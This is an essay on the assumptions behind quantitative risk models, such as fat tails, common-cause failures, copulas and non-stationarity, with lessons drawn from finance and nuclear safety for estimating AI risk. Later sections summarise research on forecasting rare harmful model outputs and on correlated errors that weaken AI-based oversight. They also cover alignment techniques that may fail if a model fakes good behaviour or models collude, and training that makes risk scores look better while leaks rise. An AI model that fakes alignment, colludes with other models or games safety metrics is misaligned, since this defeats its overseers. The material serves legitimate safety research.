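| $1 billion, but $1,001 billion one time in 100 | $550 million | $1 billion | $51 billion |

From the first row to the second, the tail becomes much fatter, yet value at risk falls by half. Value at risk stays the same from the second row to the third, although the rare attack becomes about ten times as costly. A company required to keep its value at risk below a limit could therefore do so by accepting more exposure to the rare attack.

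The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, replaced value at risk at the 99% level with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level in its 2016 market risk standard. It made the change because value at risk does not capture losses in the tail. Both measures equal about 2.3 standard deviations for Gaussian losses, but for the Student t distribution above, value at risk is 2.6 standard deviations and expected shortfall is 2.9.

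Expected shortfall still depends on a model of the tail. A year of 250 trading days contains only about six days in the worst 2.5%, so the average loss over those days is very uncertain. If losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1 or less, expected shortfall is infinite.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events larger than any in the data. It rests on a result similar to the central limit theorem. For most common distributions, the losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The probability that a loss above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is:

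P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy / β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and the shape parameter ξ determines the kind of tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. An analyst picks a threshold, fits β and ξ to the losses above it, and extends the curve to larger losses.

The method needs many extreme losses, but analysts of catastrophes have few. Suppose an analyst has 20 losses above the threshold and estimates ξ at 0.5. By the usual large-sample formula, the standard error is (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of losses, or about 0.34. The 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.16 to 1.16, so the data are compatible with either a tail that has an upper limit or one whose average is infinite. With 1,000 losses above the threshold, the interval would narrow to between 0.41 and 0.59.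 Lowering the threshold adds data, but the approximation may not hold for the smaller losses it brings in. The theory also assumes that future losses will come from the same process as past ones.

### Forecasting rare AI behaviour

Extreme value theory suits rare AI model behaviour better than it suits catastrophes, because developers can run as many tests as their budgets allow. Even so, a developer may test a model on thousands of prompts and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small set of prompts to predict the worst response to a much larger set.

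An AI model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may still have, say, a 0.1% probability p of producing one. The researchers turn this probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above it. They use this line to estimate the score that, for example, one prompt in 100,000 should exceed.

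In an invented example, one test prompt in 100 has a probability p of at least 0.06% of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1.1%. The corresponding scores are −2.0 and −1.5, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest expected score by 0.5. If that pattern continues, the highest score among 100,000 prompts should be around −0.5, which corresponds to a p of about 19%.

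For the main test, the team had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base versions of both. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A comparison method that fitted a Gaussian curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. As in Mandelbrot's problem, a curve fitted to mostly ordinary cases tended to underestimate the extreme ones.

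The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for the Gaussian method. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The probabilities were small, so the average errors were below two percentage points, but a small probability matters if millions of people send similar prompts.

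Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to each prompt takes a lot of compute. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

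Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the method fails consistently. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that an AI model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low.

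Part of their explanation is that the tail may curve away from the line. Real use may also include a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is of this kind, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real ones will include about a hundred. No statistical method can use the test data to account for these prompts if the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a substance from a single instruction, so their prompts were probably more uniform than real ones.

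Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the AI model until its worst scores lie close to the line, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A gentler version reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The approach is risky because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. In one run without the researchers' safeguard against this, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers also warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

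In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer, so forecasters no longer need one fixed sentence as a stand-in. They alter a copy of the AI model so that it misbehaves more often, sample its answers, and weight each harmful one according to how likely the original model is to produce it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. Their results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B show why repeated sampling is needed. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. Rephrasing a request about spreading xenophobia also raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

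Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. However, the set contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests, and the researchers split it at random, so the 30% included other versions of most requests in the 70%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about kinds of request that testers have not thought of.

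All three studies estimate how likely an AI model is to misbehave. A risk model also needs an estimate of how severe the resulting harm would be, and the distribution of that severity has its own tail.

### What a limit on harm removes

Modellers often choose the tail of the loss distribution without discussing it. *Dark Speculation* draws the size of each loss from an exponential distribution in the simplest version of its loss model. About one loss in 22,000 is then more than ten times the average, compared with one in 164 under a power law with the same average and a tail exponent of 1.5. The paper treats the exponential as only one possible choice, but anyone who adopts it as a default also assumes a thin tail.

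A bounded distribution gives losses above its upper limit a probability of zero. In the textbook use of the PERT distribution, this limit is the expert's highest value. Murray and colleagues instead fit the distribution to the expert's confidence range, so the limit can lie above the highest value the expert called plausible.

Righetti did not set an upper limit on deaths in the estimate for engineered viruses, but the estimate can be used to show the effect of one. On the lognormal curve described earlier, the average is about 58,000 deaths a year. Cutting the curve off at 305,000, the top of Righetti's 90% range, would remove only about 3% of the simulated outcomes but lower the average to about 33,000.

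Experts also tend to base their highest plausible value on the largest event they know of. *Dark Speculation* uses the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. Some limits have a better basis, such as the fact that no event can kill more people than are alive. If losses follow a power law with a minimum of $1 million and an exponent of 1.1, counting every loss above $1 billion as exactly $1 billion changes one loss in 2,000 and lowers the average from $11 million to $6 million. A reader who sees only the $6 million can't tell that the limit nearly halved the average.

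### The case against fitted fat tails

Assuming a fat tail can be as arbitrary as assuming a thin one. Mandelbrot proposed infinite variance as a general description of markets, but the blog post *eugene fama first paper* (2011) notes that researchers with much better data found that his family of curves does not fit market returns. The Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom doesn't fit every market either. It puts 0.32% of days beyond five standard deviations in either direction, compared with 0.12% for the shares Fama studied.

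AI risk models have far less data than that. Suppose experts agree that one successful attack in 100 costs more than $1 billion. If losses beyond that point follow a power law, their average is $1.5 billion with an exponent of 3, $3 billion with 1.5 and $11 billion with 1.1. The experts' agreement doesn't favour any of these exponents, so an analyst who wants an alarming result can choose 1.1 and defend it as caution. Reporting the expected loss for several exponents and limits at least makes the choice visible.

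The economist Martin Weitzman took the argument for fat tails to its extreme in a 2009 article on the economics of catastrophic climate change. He considered a society whose future economic growth follows a Gaussian distribution with an unknown standard deviation. Averaging over the possible standard deviations produces a Student t distribution, which has fat tails even though each Gaussian has thin ones. For example, someone who has seen four Gaussian observations, and knows nothing else about the distribution, should predict the next one with a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

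Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero. The chance of near-total ruin then shrinks more slowly than the harm from it grows, so the expected benefit of protecting future consumption is infinite. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem", but he did not conclude that society should spend everything on prevention. He put a limit on the worst outcome to keep the answer finite, and found that the answer depended heavily on the limit.

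William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The tail must be sufficiently fat, and the value of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck argued that unlimited value makes little sense. Once an analyst limits it, the expected benefit is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. For AI risks that include human extinction, the value placed on the worst outcome may therefore affect a cost-benefit result as much as the shape of the tail, and analysts can't determine that value from loss data.

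## Assumptions about independence

A risk model can describe severity correctly and still understate the risk if it multiplies the probabilities of several failures as though they were independent. Suppose a developer has three safeguards against the same misuse, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million cases (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). A few thousand tests are enough to estimate each 1% rate, but they provide almost no evidence for the one-in-a-million figure, which comes from the assumption of independence.

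Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures have a common cause that disables all three, such as a fault in software they share. Reliability engineers describe this with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s for nuclear reactors. If Q is the probability that one safeguard fails and β is the share of its failures with a common cause, the probability that all n safeguards fail is approximately:

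P(all fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

With Q at 1% and β at 5%, the common cause contributes 0.0005 and the coincidence of three separate failures contributes 0.0000009. The total is about one in 2,000, roughly 500 times the figure if the failures were independent.

| Safeguards, each failing 1% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
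| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |

A third safeguard cuts the risk a hundredfold if failures are independent, but only by about 15% if the common cause is included, and a fourth then does almost nothing. The total risk can't fall below βQ, the probability of a shared failure, so the developer can claim a risk of one in a million only if β is below one in 10,000. To show that with 95% confidence, the developer would need to observe about 30,000 failures, none of them shared. For a safeguard that fails 1% of the time, that would take about three million tests.

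### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) met this problem in its first attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that the NRC's predecessor began the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with a team of more than 50 people. The team drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts. By combining the probabilities along the branches, they estimated that each reactor would have a core meltdown about once in 20,000 years.

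The team knew that failures could share a common cause. When they couldn't tell how far several failures depended on one another, they calculated the joint probability for full independence and for complete dependence and took the geometric mean. For the three safeguards above, those probabilities are one in a million and one in 100, so the method gives one in 10,000 without using any information about the actual equipment.

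On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final report came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back one another up. This happened partly because the cables of redundant systems ran closer together than the rules allowed. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) report in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that seven of the eleven valves that relieved pressure in the reactor failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours.

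Those last four valves all ran on compressed air from one tank, and they failed when it ran out. WASH-1400 treated the time of failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues remark that the same reasoning would give a car that has just covered 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of covering 500 miles on the next.

The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the committee that the NRC set up in 1977 to review WASH-1400. The committee's report uses the same example of three independent events, each with a probability of one in 100, and points out another benefit of independence. Single failures happen often enough for engineers to study them before an accident becomes likely. If a plant uses its three safeguards 10,000 times, each fails about 100 times, but the chance of an accident is only 1%. With the 5% common cause, the same 10,000 occasions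 would lead to about five accidents.

The committee praised the method of event and fault trees, but it wasn't convinced that WASH-1400 had fully covered common causes. The team had looked for them only in accident sequences it had already selected for other reasons, but a common cause can make a neglected sequence important. The committee concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It couldn't say whether the probabilities were too high or too low, since the study had also ignored the ability of trained staff to improvise. An industry response, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the figures were probably too pessimistic and that, at worst, they were too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

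The NRC later rejected parts of the study, according to a history published by the American Nuclear Society. Engineers kept the method and added common causes to it in two ways. If they can identify a shared cause, such as a fire or a common power supply, they now put it in the trees as a separate event. The framework that Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues (1988) wrote for the NRC and the power industry covers the remaining dependent failures, whose causes are not in the trees. Analysts estimate these from records of past failures. The popular alpha-factor model, for example, uses the share of failure events in which one, two, three or more components failed together. An NRC database supports this model, as O'Connor and Mosleh note in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. AI risk modellers have no public record of this kind for safeguards, so they would have to guess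 a number like β.

### The Gaussian copula

Banks faced the same problem with loans. To create a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), an issuer pools debts, such as corporate bonds or mortgage securities, and divides the income from them into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after all those below it are gone. The top tranche's safety therefore depends mainly on how likely many borrowers are to default together.

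In *On Default Correlation* (2000), David X. Li, then at the risk-software company RiskMetrics, proposed calculating this with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. Li's version works with the time until each borrower defaults, but the logic is easier to follow for a fixed period:

1. Estimate each borrower's probability of default, p, from bond prices, ratings or past defaults.
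2. Give each borrower a hidden score from a Gaussian distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The borrower defaults if the score falls below the value that a share p of scores lie below. For a 5% probability, that value is −1.64.
3. Link the scores. In the simplest version, one correlation number ρ applies to every pair, and borrower i's score is √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ. M is a shared factor, often read as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck.
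4. Draw M and all the Z values many times and count the defaults in each draw. This gives the distribution of losses on the whole pool.
5. Read off how often losses reach a given tranche. A rating agency compares that probability with the one it allows for each rating.

The method is attractive because each borrower keeps the default probability from the first step, whatever the correlation. One extra number then determines how all the borrowers behave together.

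The result is very sensitive to that number. For example, a very large pool might consist of equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default and no recovery, and have a top tranche that is safe until losses exceed 20% of the pool.

| Correlation between scores | Average loss on the pool | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | practically zero |
| 5% | 5% | 1 in 8,800 |
| 10% | 5% | 1 in 270 |
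| 20% | 5% | 1 in 43 |
| 30% | 5% | 1 in 23 |

Raising the correlation from 5% to 10% makes a loss on the top tranche about 33 times as likely but does not change the average loss on the pool. An analyst who checks the model only against average losses will not notice a wrong correlation.

### Tail dependence

Even with the right correlation, the Gaussian copula can understate how often extreme outcomes occur together, because its tail dependence is zero unless the variables are perfectly correlated. Tail dependence is the probability that one variable is in its worst outcomes given that another is, in the limit as "worst" becomes more extreme. When it is zero, the variables behave increasingly as though they were unrelated as outcomes become more extreme.

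For a Gaussian copula it is zero whenever ρ is below one. Suppose one score is very low, at −x. The other then follows a Gaussian distribution with an average of −ρx and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), and the chance that it also lies below −x is:

Φ(−x × √[(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)])

Φ(z) is the share of a Gaussian distribution below z. As x grows, the expression in brackets falls without limit, so the chance goes to zero. Tail dependence is twice the limit of this chance, so it is also zero. With a correlation of 0.5, if one score is among its worst 5%, there is a 24% chance that the other is too. This chance falls to 13% for the worst 1% and about 2% for the worst 0.01%.

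A t copula does not have this property. To construct one, a modeller takes correlated Gaussian scores and divides all of them by the same random number, so that a value near zero makes every score extreme at once. That shared divisor acts as a common cause. With ν degrees of freedom, the tail dependence λ is:

λ = 2 × T(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)])

T is the cumulative probability for a Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With three degrees of freedom and a correlation of 50%, λ is 31%, so the chance of a joint disaster levels off instead of falling to zero. λ is still 12% when the correlation is zero, which shows that uncorrelated variables need not be independent.

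### Did the formula cause the financial crisis?

When Standard & Poor's rated a CDO AAA, its top rating, it implied a 0.12% chance of default within five years. About 28% of AAA-rated CDOs defaulted, more than 200 times the implied rate, according to S&P figures cited in Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). In a 2009 *Wired* article, Felix Salmon called Li's equation "the formula that killed Wall Street", and the name stuck.

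The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears examined this story in two 2014 articles, drawing on 114 interviews with people in the market. They found that many of the banks' mathematicians criticised the Gaussian copula harshly, and some denied that it was a proper model at all. Nearly all the mathematicians kept using it, because it gave traders at different banks a common way to talk about prices and let a bank record the profit on a deal at the outset, which affected bonuses. Parts of the model were older than Li's paper.

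In their account, the worst damage came from CDOs built out of mortgage securities, for which the rating agencies' relatively simple models mattered more than the banks' own pricing models. The people who arranged these deals understood the agencies' models and exploited them. Banks had developed their copula models mainly for CDOs based on corporate debt, which held up far better.

The correlation was especially easy to underestimate for mortgage CDOs because they often held tranches of other mortgage pools. In a large pool, the bad luck of individual homeowners averages out, so whether a tranche fails depends mostly on shared conditions such as national house prices. Tranches of different pools therefore tend to fail together, even if the correlation between individual mortgages is low. Suppose a CDO holds many such tranches, each with a 5% chance of failing. An analyst who assumes a 10%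 correlation would put the chance that the CDO's top tranche fails at one in 270, as in the table. If the tranches it holds all fail together, the true chance is one in 20.

The popular story, which blames the Gaussian copula, is therefore too simple. A t copula would have given higher probabilities of joint default, but a Gaussian copula with a much higher correlation would also have shown the danger. The model contributed to the failure mainly by reducing an assumption about the whole housing market to a single correlation, which investors never saw beside the AAA rating.

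### Correlated errors in AI models

AI developers often use one AI model to check another, and buyers may hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

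Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. As models improve, each may make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to all of them. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer. Yet the two gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer would have gained almost no diversity by buying both.

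These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, so they are not values of β. The risk from a pair of safeguards depends on how often the second fails when the first does. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so even models with no shared training would agree more often than if they guessed at random.

When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others without an answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from its own company. They also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of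 that agreement is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere, but assuming independence would still have underestimated the share without an interview by a factor of about 60.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity differently in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using the probabilities that models assign to every answer and correcting for accuracy. They too found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. Because the two measures agree, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one definition.

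### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe their approach to safety as defence in depth, using several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this protection depends on the layers failing independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, one in ten if their failures always coincide, and one in 200 under the beta-factor model with β at 5%.

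Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques, which aim to make AI models behave as intended, with seven conditions that could make the techniques fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. In the first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the better ones. In the second, an AI model does the rating, following written principles. In the third, weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

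In Dung and Mai's analysis, all three techniques share five weaknesses. They may fail if capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly, if the model learns early to fake good behaviour, or if later training on a narrow bad task spreads misbehaviour widely. They may also fail if judging an answer is no easier than producing it, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. The two techniques that involve several AI models share a sixth weakness, which is that those models may collude.

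A different pair, debate and representation engineering, shares far fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that fakes good behaviour. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly and does not rely on judging its answers. The only weakness that clearly affects both is that they may not work in new situations. Dung and Mai argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than one that fails less often but shares its weaknesses with the rest. However, nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, so the low overlap between the two techniques doesn't yet provide protection.

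Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are uncertain. For example, in their table they list one technique, iterated amplification, as vulnerable to neither deception nor collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Their ratings also don't include how likely each condition is, and the joint risk depends on that. If there is a 2% chance that a model fakes good behaviour well enough to defeat every technique in use, the chance that all of them fail is at least 2%, however reliable each one is otherwise.

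### Capability as a common cause

On the attacker's side of a risk model, the AI model's general ability can be a common cause, like the attackers' skill in the earlier example. It can distort the result even when the estimate for each step is right on average.

In an invented example, an attack has three steps, and there is a 20% chance that next year's AI model is strong and an 80% chance that it is weak. Each step succeeds 50% of the time with a strong model and 5% of the time with a weak one. An expert who averages over both possibilities correctly puts each step at 14%. Multiplying the three averages gives a 0.27% chance of a successful attack. But the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time with the strong model and almost never with the weak one, so the true chance is 2.5%, about nine times as high.

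The steps in this example are independent once the AI model's strength is known. The error comes from averaging over the uncertainty before multiplying rather than after. SaferAI's simulation avoids part of this error by using the same benchmark scores for every step.

### Ways to model dependence

*Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) states that the probability of A and B is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, a rule that every method has to respect. The number of conditional probabilities grows quickly as events are added. Ten safeguards that can each work or fail have 1,024 possible combinations, so a complete description needs 1,023 probabilities. The practical methods reduce this number by assuming a simpler form of dependence.

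| Method | Numbers needed for ten safeguards | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 10 | Ignores every common cause |
| Beta factor | 11 | A common cause disables all ten or none |
| Gaussian copula with one correlation | 11 | Treats all pairs alike and has no tail dependence |
| t copula with one correlation | 12 | Data on joint extremes are needed to set its tail |
| Common parent with two states | 21 | Covers only the causes that the modeller names |
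| Gaussian copula with a correlation for each pair | 55 | Few pairs have enough joint failures to estimate |
| Bounds without any assumption about dependence | 10 | Often too wide to be useful |

A common parent is a variable in a Bayesian network that influences several others, such as the strength of the AI model in the last example. It lets critics see the proposed cause and argue about it, whereas a correlation of 30% doesn't show what connects the failures. Touzet and colleagues recommend both Bayesian networks and copulas for AI risk models. Jackson and colleagues note that it is hard to get well-calibrated values for a network from experts. An expert who struggles to estimate one failure rate will struggle more to estimate two, one if the AI model is strong and another if it is weak.

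A developer can get some of these numbers by running all the safeguards on the same test cases and counting joint failures. With three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, 10,000 cases should produce about five joint failures if β is 5%, and almost certainly none if the safeguards are independent. The test can't reveal a common cause that appears only outside the test set.

Bounds don't require such data. The chance that all the safeguards fail can't exceed the failure rate of the best one, so for three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, it is between zero and 1%. That range is valid but not very informative. Bounds are much more useful when any one event is enough to cause harm. If an attacker has three possible routes and each works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one works is between 1% and 3%, whatever the dependence between them.

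Dependence can also lower a risk estimate, as in the earlier example of an attack with two ways in. A developer can create this kind of dependence by designing one safeguard to catch what another misses. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1% of the time overall, but the second fails in only 0.1% of the cases that get past the first. They then fail together in 1 of every 100,000 cases, a tenth of the rate if they were independent.

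People's reactions can have the same effect. An early failure may alert defenders and make the later steps of an attack harder, so multiplying success rates from attacks that nobody noticed would overstate the risk. At Browns Ferry, the staff improvised as one system after another failed, and Lewis and colleagues credit them with saving the reactor.

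## Assumptions that the future resembles the past

An analyst who uses last year's frequencies to estimate next year's risk assumes stationarity. But the process behind the data may drift or jump to a new regime, and people may change their behaviour because of the risk model. All three happened in finance between 1998 and 2008.

### Drift and a jump in American mortgages

In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (2011), the economists Yuliya Demyanyk and Otto Van Hemert found that the quality of American subprime loans had worsened for six years in a row before the crisis. Much of this decline didn't show up in default rates because house prices were rising, and a borrower who can't keep up the payments can usually sell a house that has gained value and repay the loan.

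In July 2005, Ben Bernanke, then a White House adviser, said, "We've never had a decline in house prices on a nationwide basis." National prices departed from that pattern, falling by about 27% between 2006 and 2012.

Some analysts had considered a fall in house prices. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), by Kristopher Gerardi and colleagues, reproduces the scenarios that Lehman Brothers used for a pool of subprime mortgages in August 2005.

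| House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts knew that falling prices would make losses three times as large as in their central scenario. But they gave a fall only a 5% chance, and their worst case was a 14% drop in prices, about half of what happened. The probability-weighted average loss is 6.0%, and an investor who saw only that figure would not have known about the scenario in the last row.

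### Value at risk in calm and turbulent years

Value at risk had a similar weakness. The Basel Committee's rules required banks to use at least one year of past prices, and in early 2007 the recent past was calm. The daily moves of the S&P 500 had a standard deviation of about 0.65% from 2004 to 2006 and about 2.6% in 2008. If daily moves were Gaussian, a $100 million holding in the index would have a one-day 99% value at risk of $1.5 million using the earlier figure and $6.1 million using the later one. In 2008 conditions, losses would exceed $1.5 million on 28% of days instead of 1%. A long record that mixes calm and turbulent periods will also show fat tails, even if the moves within each period are Gaussian.

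In July 2009, the Basel Committee added a second measure, stressed value at risk. A bank calculates value at risk for its current portfolio using price changes from a continuous 12-month period of severe stress, such as 2007–2008. It then adds the result to the ordinary figure when it works out its required capital, without having to predict when the next crisis will come.

The method still assumes that the next crisis will look like an old one. Greek government bonds lost little in 2008, so a bank holding them would have found little stress in that year's data. In 2012, private holders gave up more than half of the bonds' face value.

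### Long-Term Capital Management and risk created by model users

Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, bet that the prices of similar assets would converge. For example, it bought older US government bonds and sold newer ones that cost slightly more. The profit on each bet was small, so the fund borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own. The borrowing seemed safe because the fund's many trades appeared unrelated.

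According to sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Long-Term Capital Management and the Sociology of Arbitrage* (2003), the correlations between the fund's trades had typically been 0.1 or lower before its collapse. The partners cautiously assumed 0.3, but in August and September 1998 the correlations reached about 0.7. For 20 equal trades, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the standard deviation of the total by half, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 more than doubles it.

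Russia's default in August 1998 set off the crisis, although Russian investments caused only a small part of LTCM's losses. MacKenzie argues that LTCM's success had attracted imitators, so many firms held much the same trades. When some of them lost money elsewhere and sold, prices moved against the rest, which then had to sell too. The prices of different trades had come to move together because the same firms held them. Price data from before the imitators arrived could not have shown this. The fund lost about $4.6 billion, and 14 banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

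In *Endogenous Risk* (2003), Jón Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin distinguish risks that come from outside a system, as bad weather does for a farmer, from risks that arise inside it when people react to events and to one another. Their main example of the second kind is the Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge that closed two days after its opening in June 2000 because it swayed from side to side. If a thousand pedestrians step independently, their sideways pushes nearly cancel out, and the chance that they all walk in step is practically zero. But once the bridge moved slightly, people adjusted their steps at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further and made still more people adjust.

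Value at risk can make banks sell at the same time in the same way. Suppose ten banks each limit their one-day value at risk to $10 million and hold the same asset, whose daily standard deviation is 1%. If returns are assumed to be normally distributed, each bank can hold about $430 million. If the measured standard deviation rises to 1.5%, each has to sell about $143 million, or $1.4 billion in total. The sales push the price down, the measured standard deviation rises again, and the banks have to sell more. Each bank's calculation would be roughly right if that bank were the only seller.

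Danielsson's earlier conclusion that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes" applies only where the people whose behaviour the model describes also respond to its results. It doesn't apply to an insurer's earthquake model, which has no effect on earthquakes. It does apply to estimates of AI risk, because a developer that gets a low estimate may release its AI model more widely or drop a safeguard, and the estimate then no longer describes the situation.

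### How growth changes an AI estimate

Steady exponential growth is a form of drift that is easy to calculate. If the frequency of incidents doubles every d months, then:

next year's average ÷ last year's average = 2^(12/d)

Every day next year comes exactly 12 months after a day last year, so with a doubling time of six months, next year's average is four times last year's, and with four months it is eight times. In the earlier example of 50 attempted attacks a year, the expected loss would rise from $100 million to $400 million or $800 million, and the chance of at least one successful attack from 5% to 18% or 33%. Using today's rate instead of last year's average reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because next year's average would still be 2.2 or 3.4 times today's rate.

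A doubling time can change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Its later estimate for newer models was about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The original report had mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, but only six data points supported it. A forecaster who waited for firm evidence would have used the slower rate in the meantime.

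Task length and the number of incidents are different quantities, so a modeller who has them grow in step is making a further assumption.

### Breaks in AI trends

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic was improving its AI models faster than before. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Their main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the central result that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

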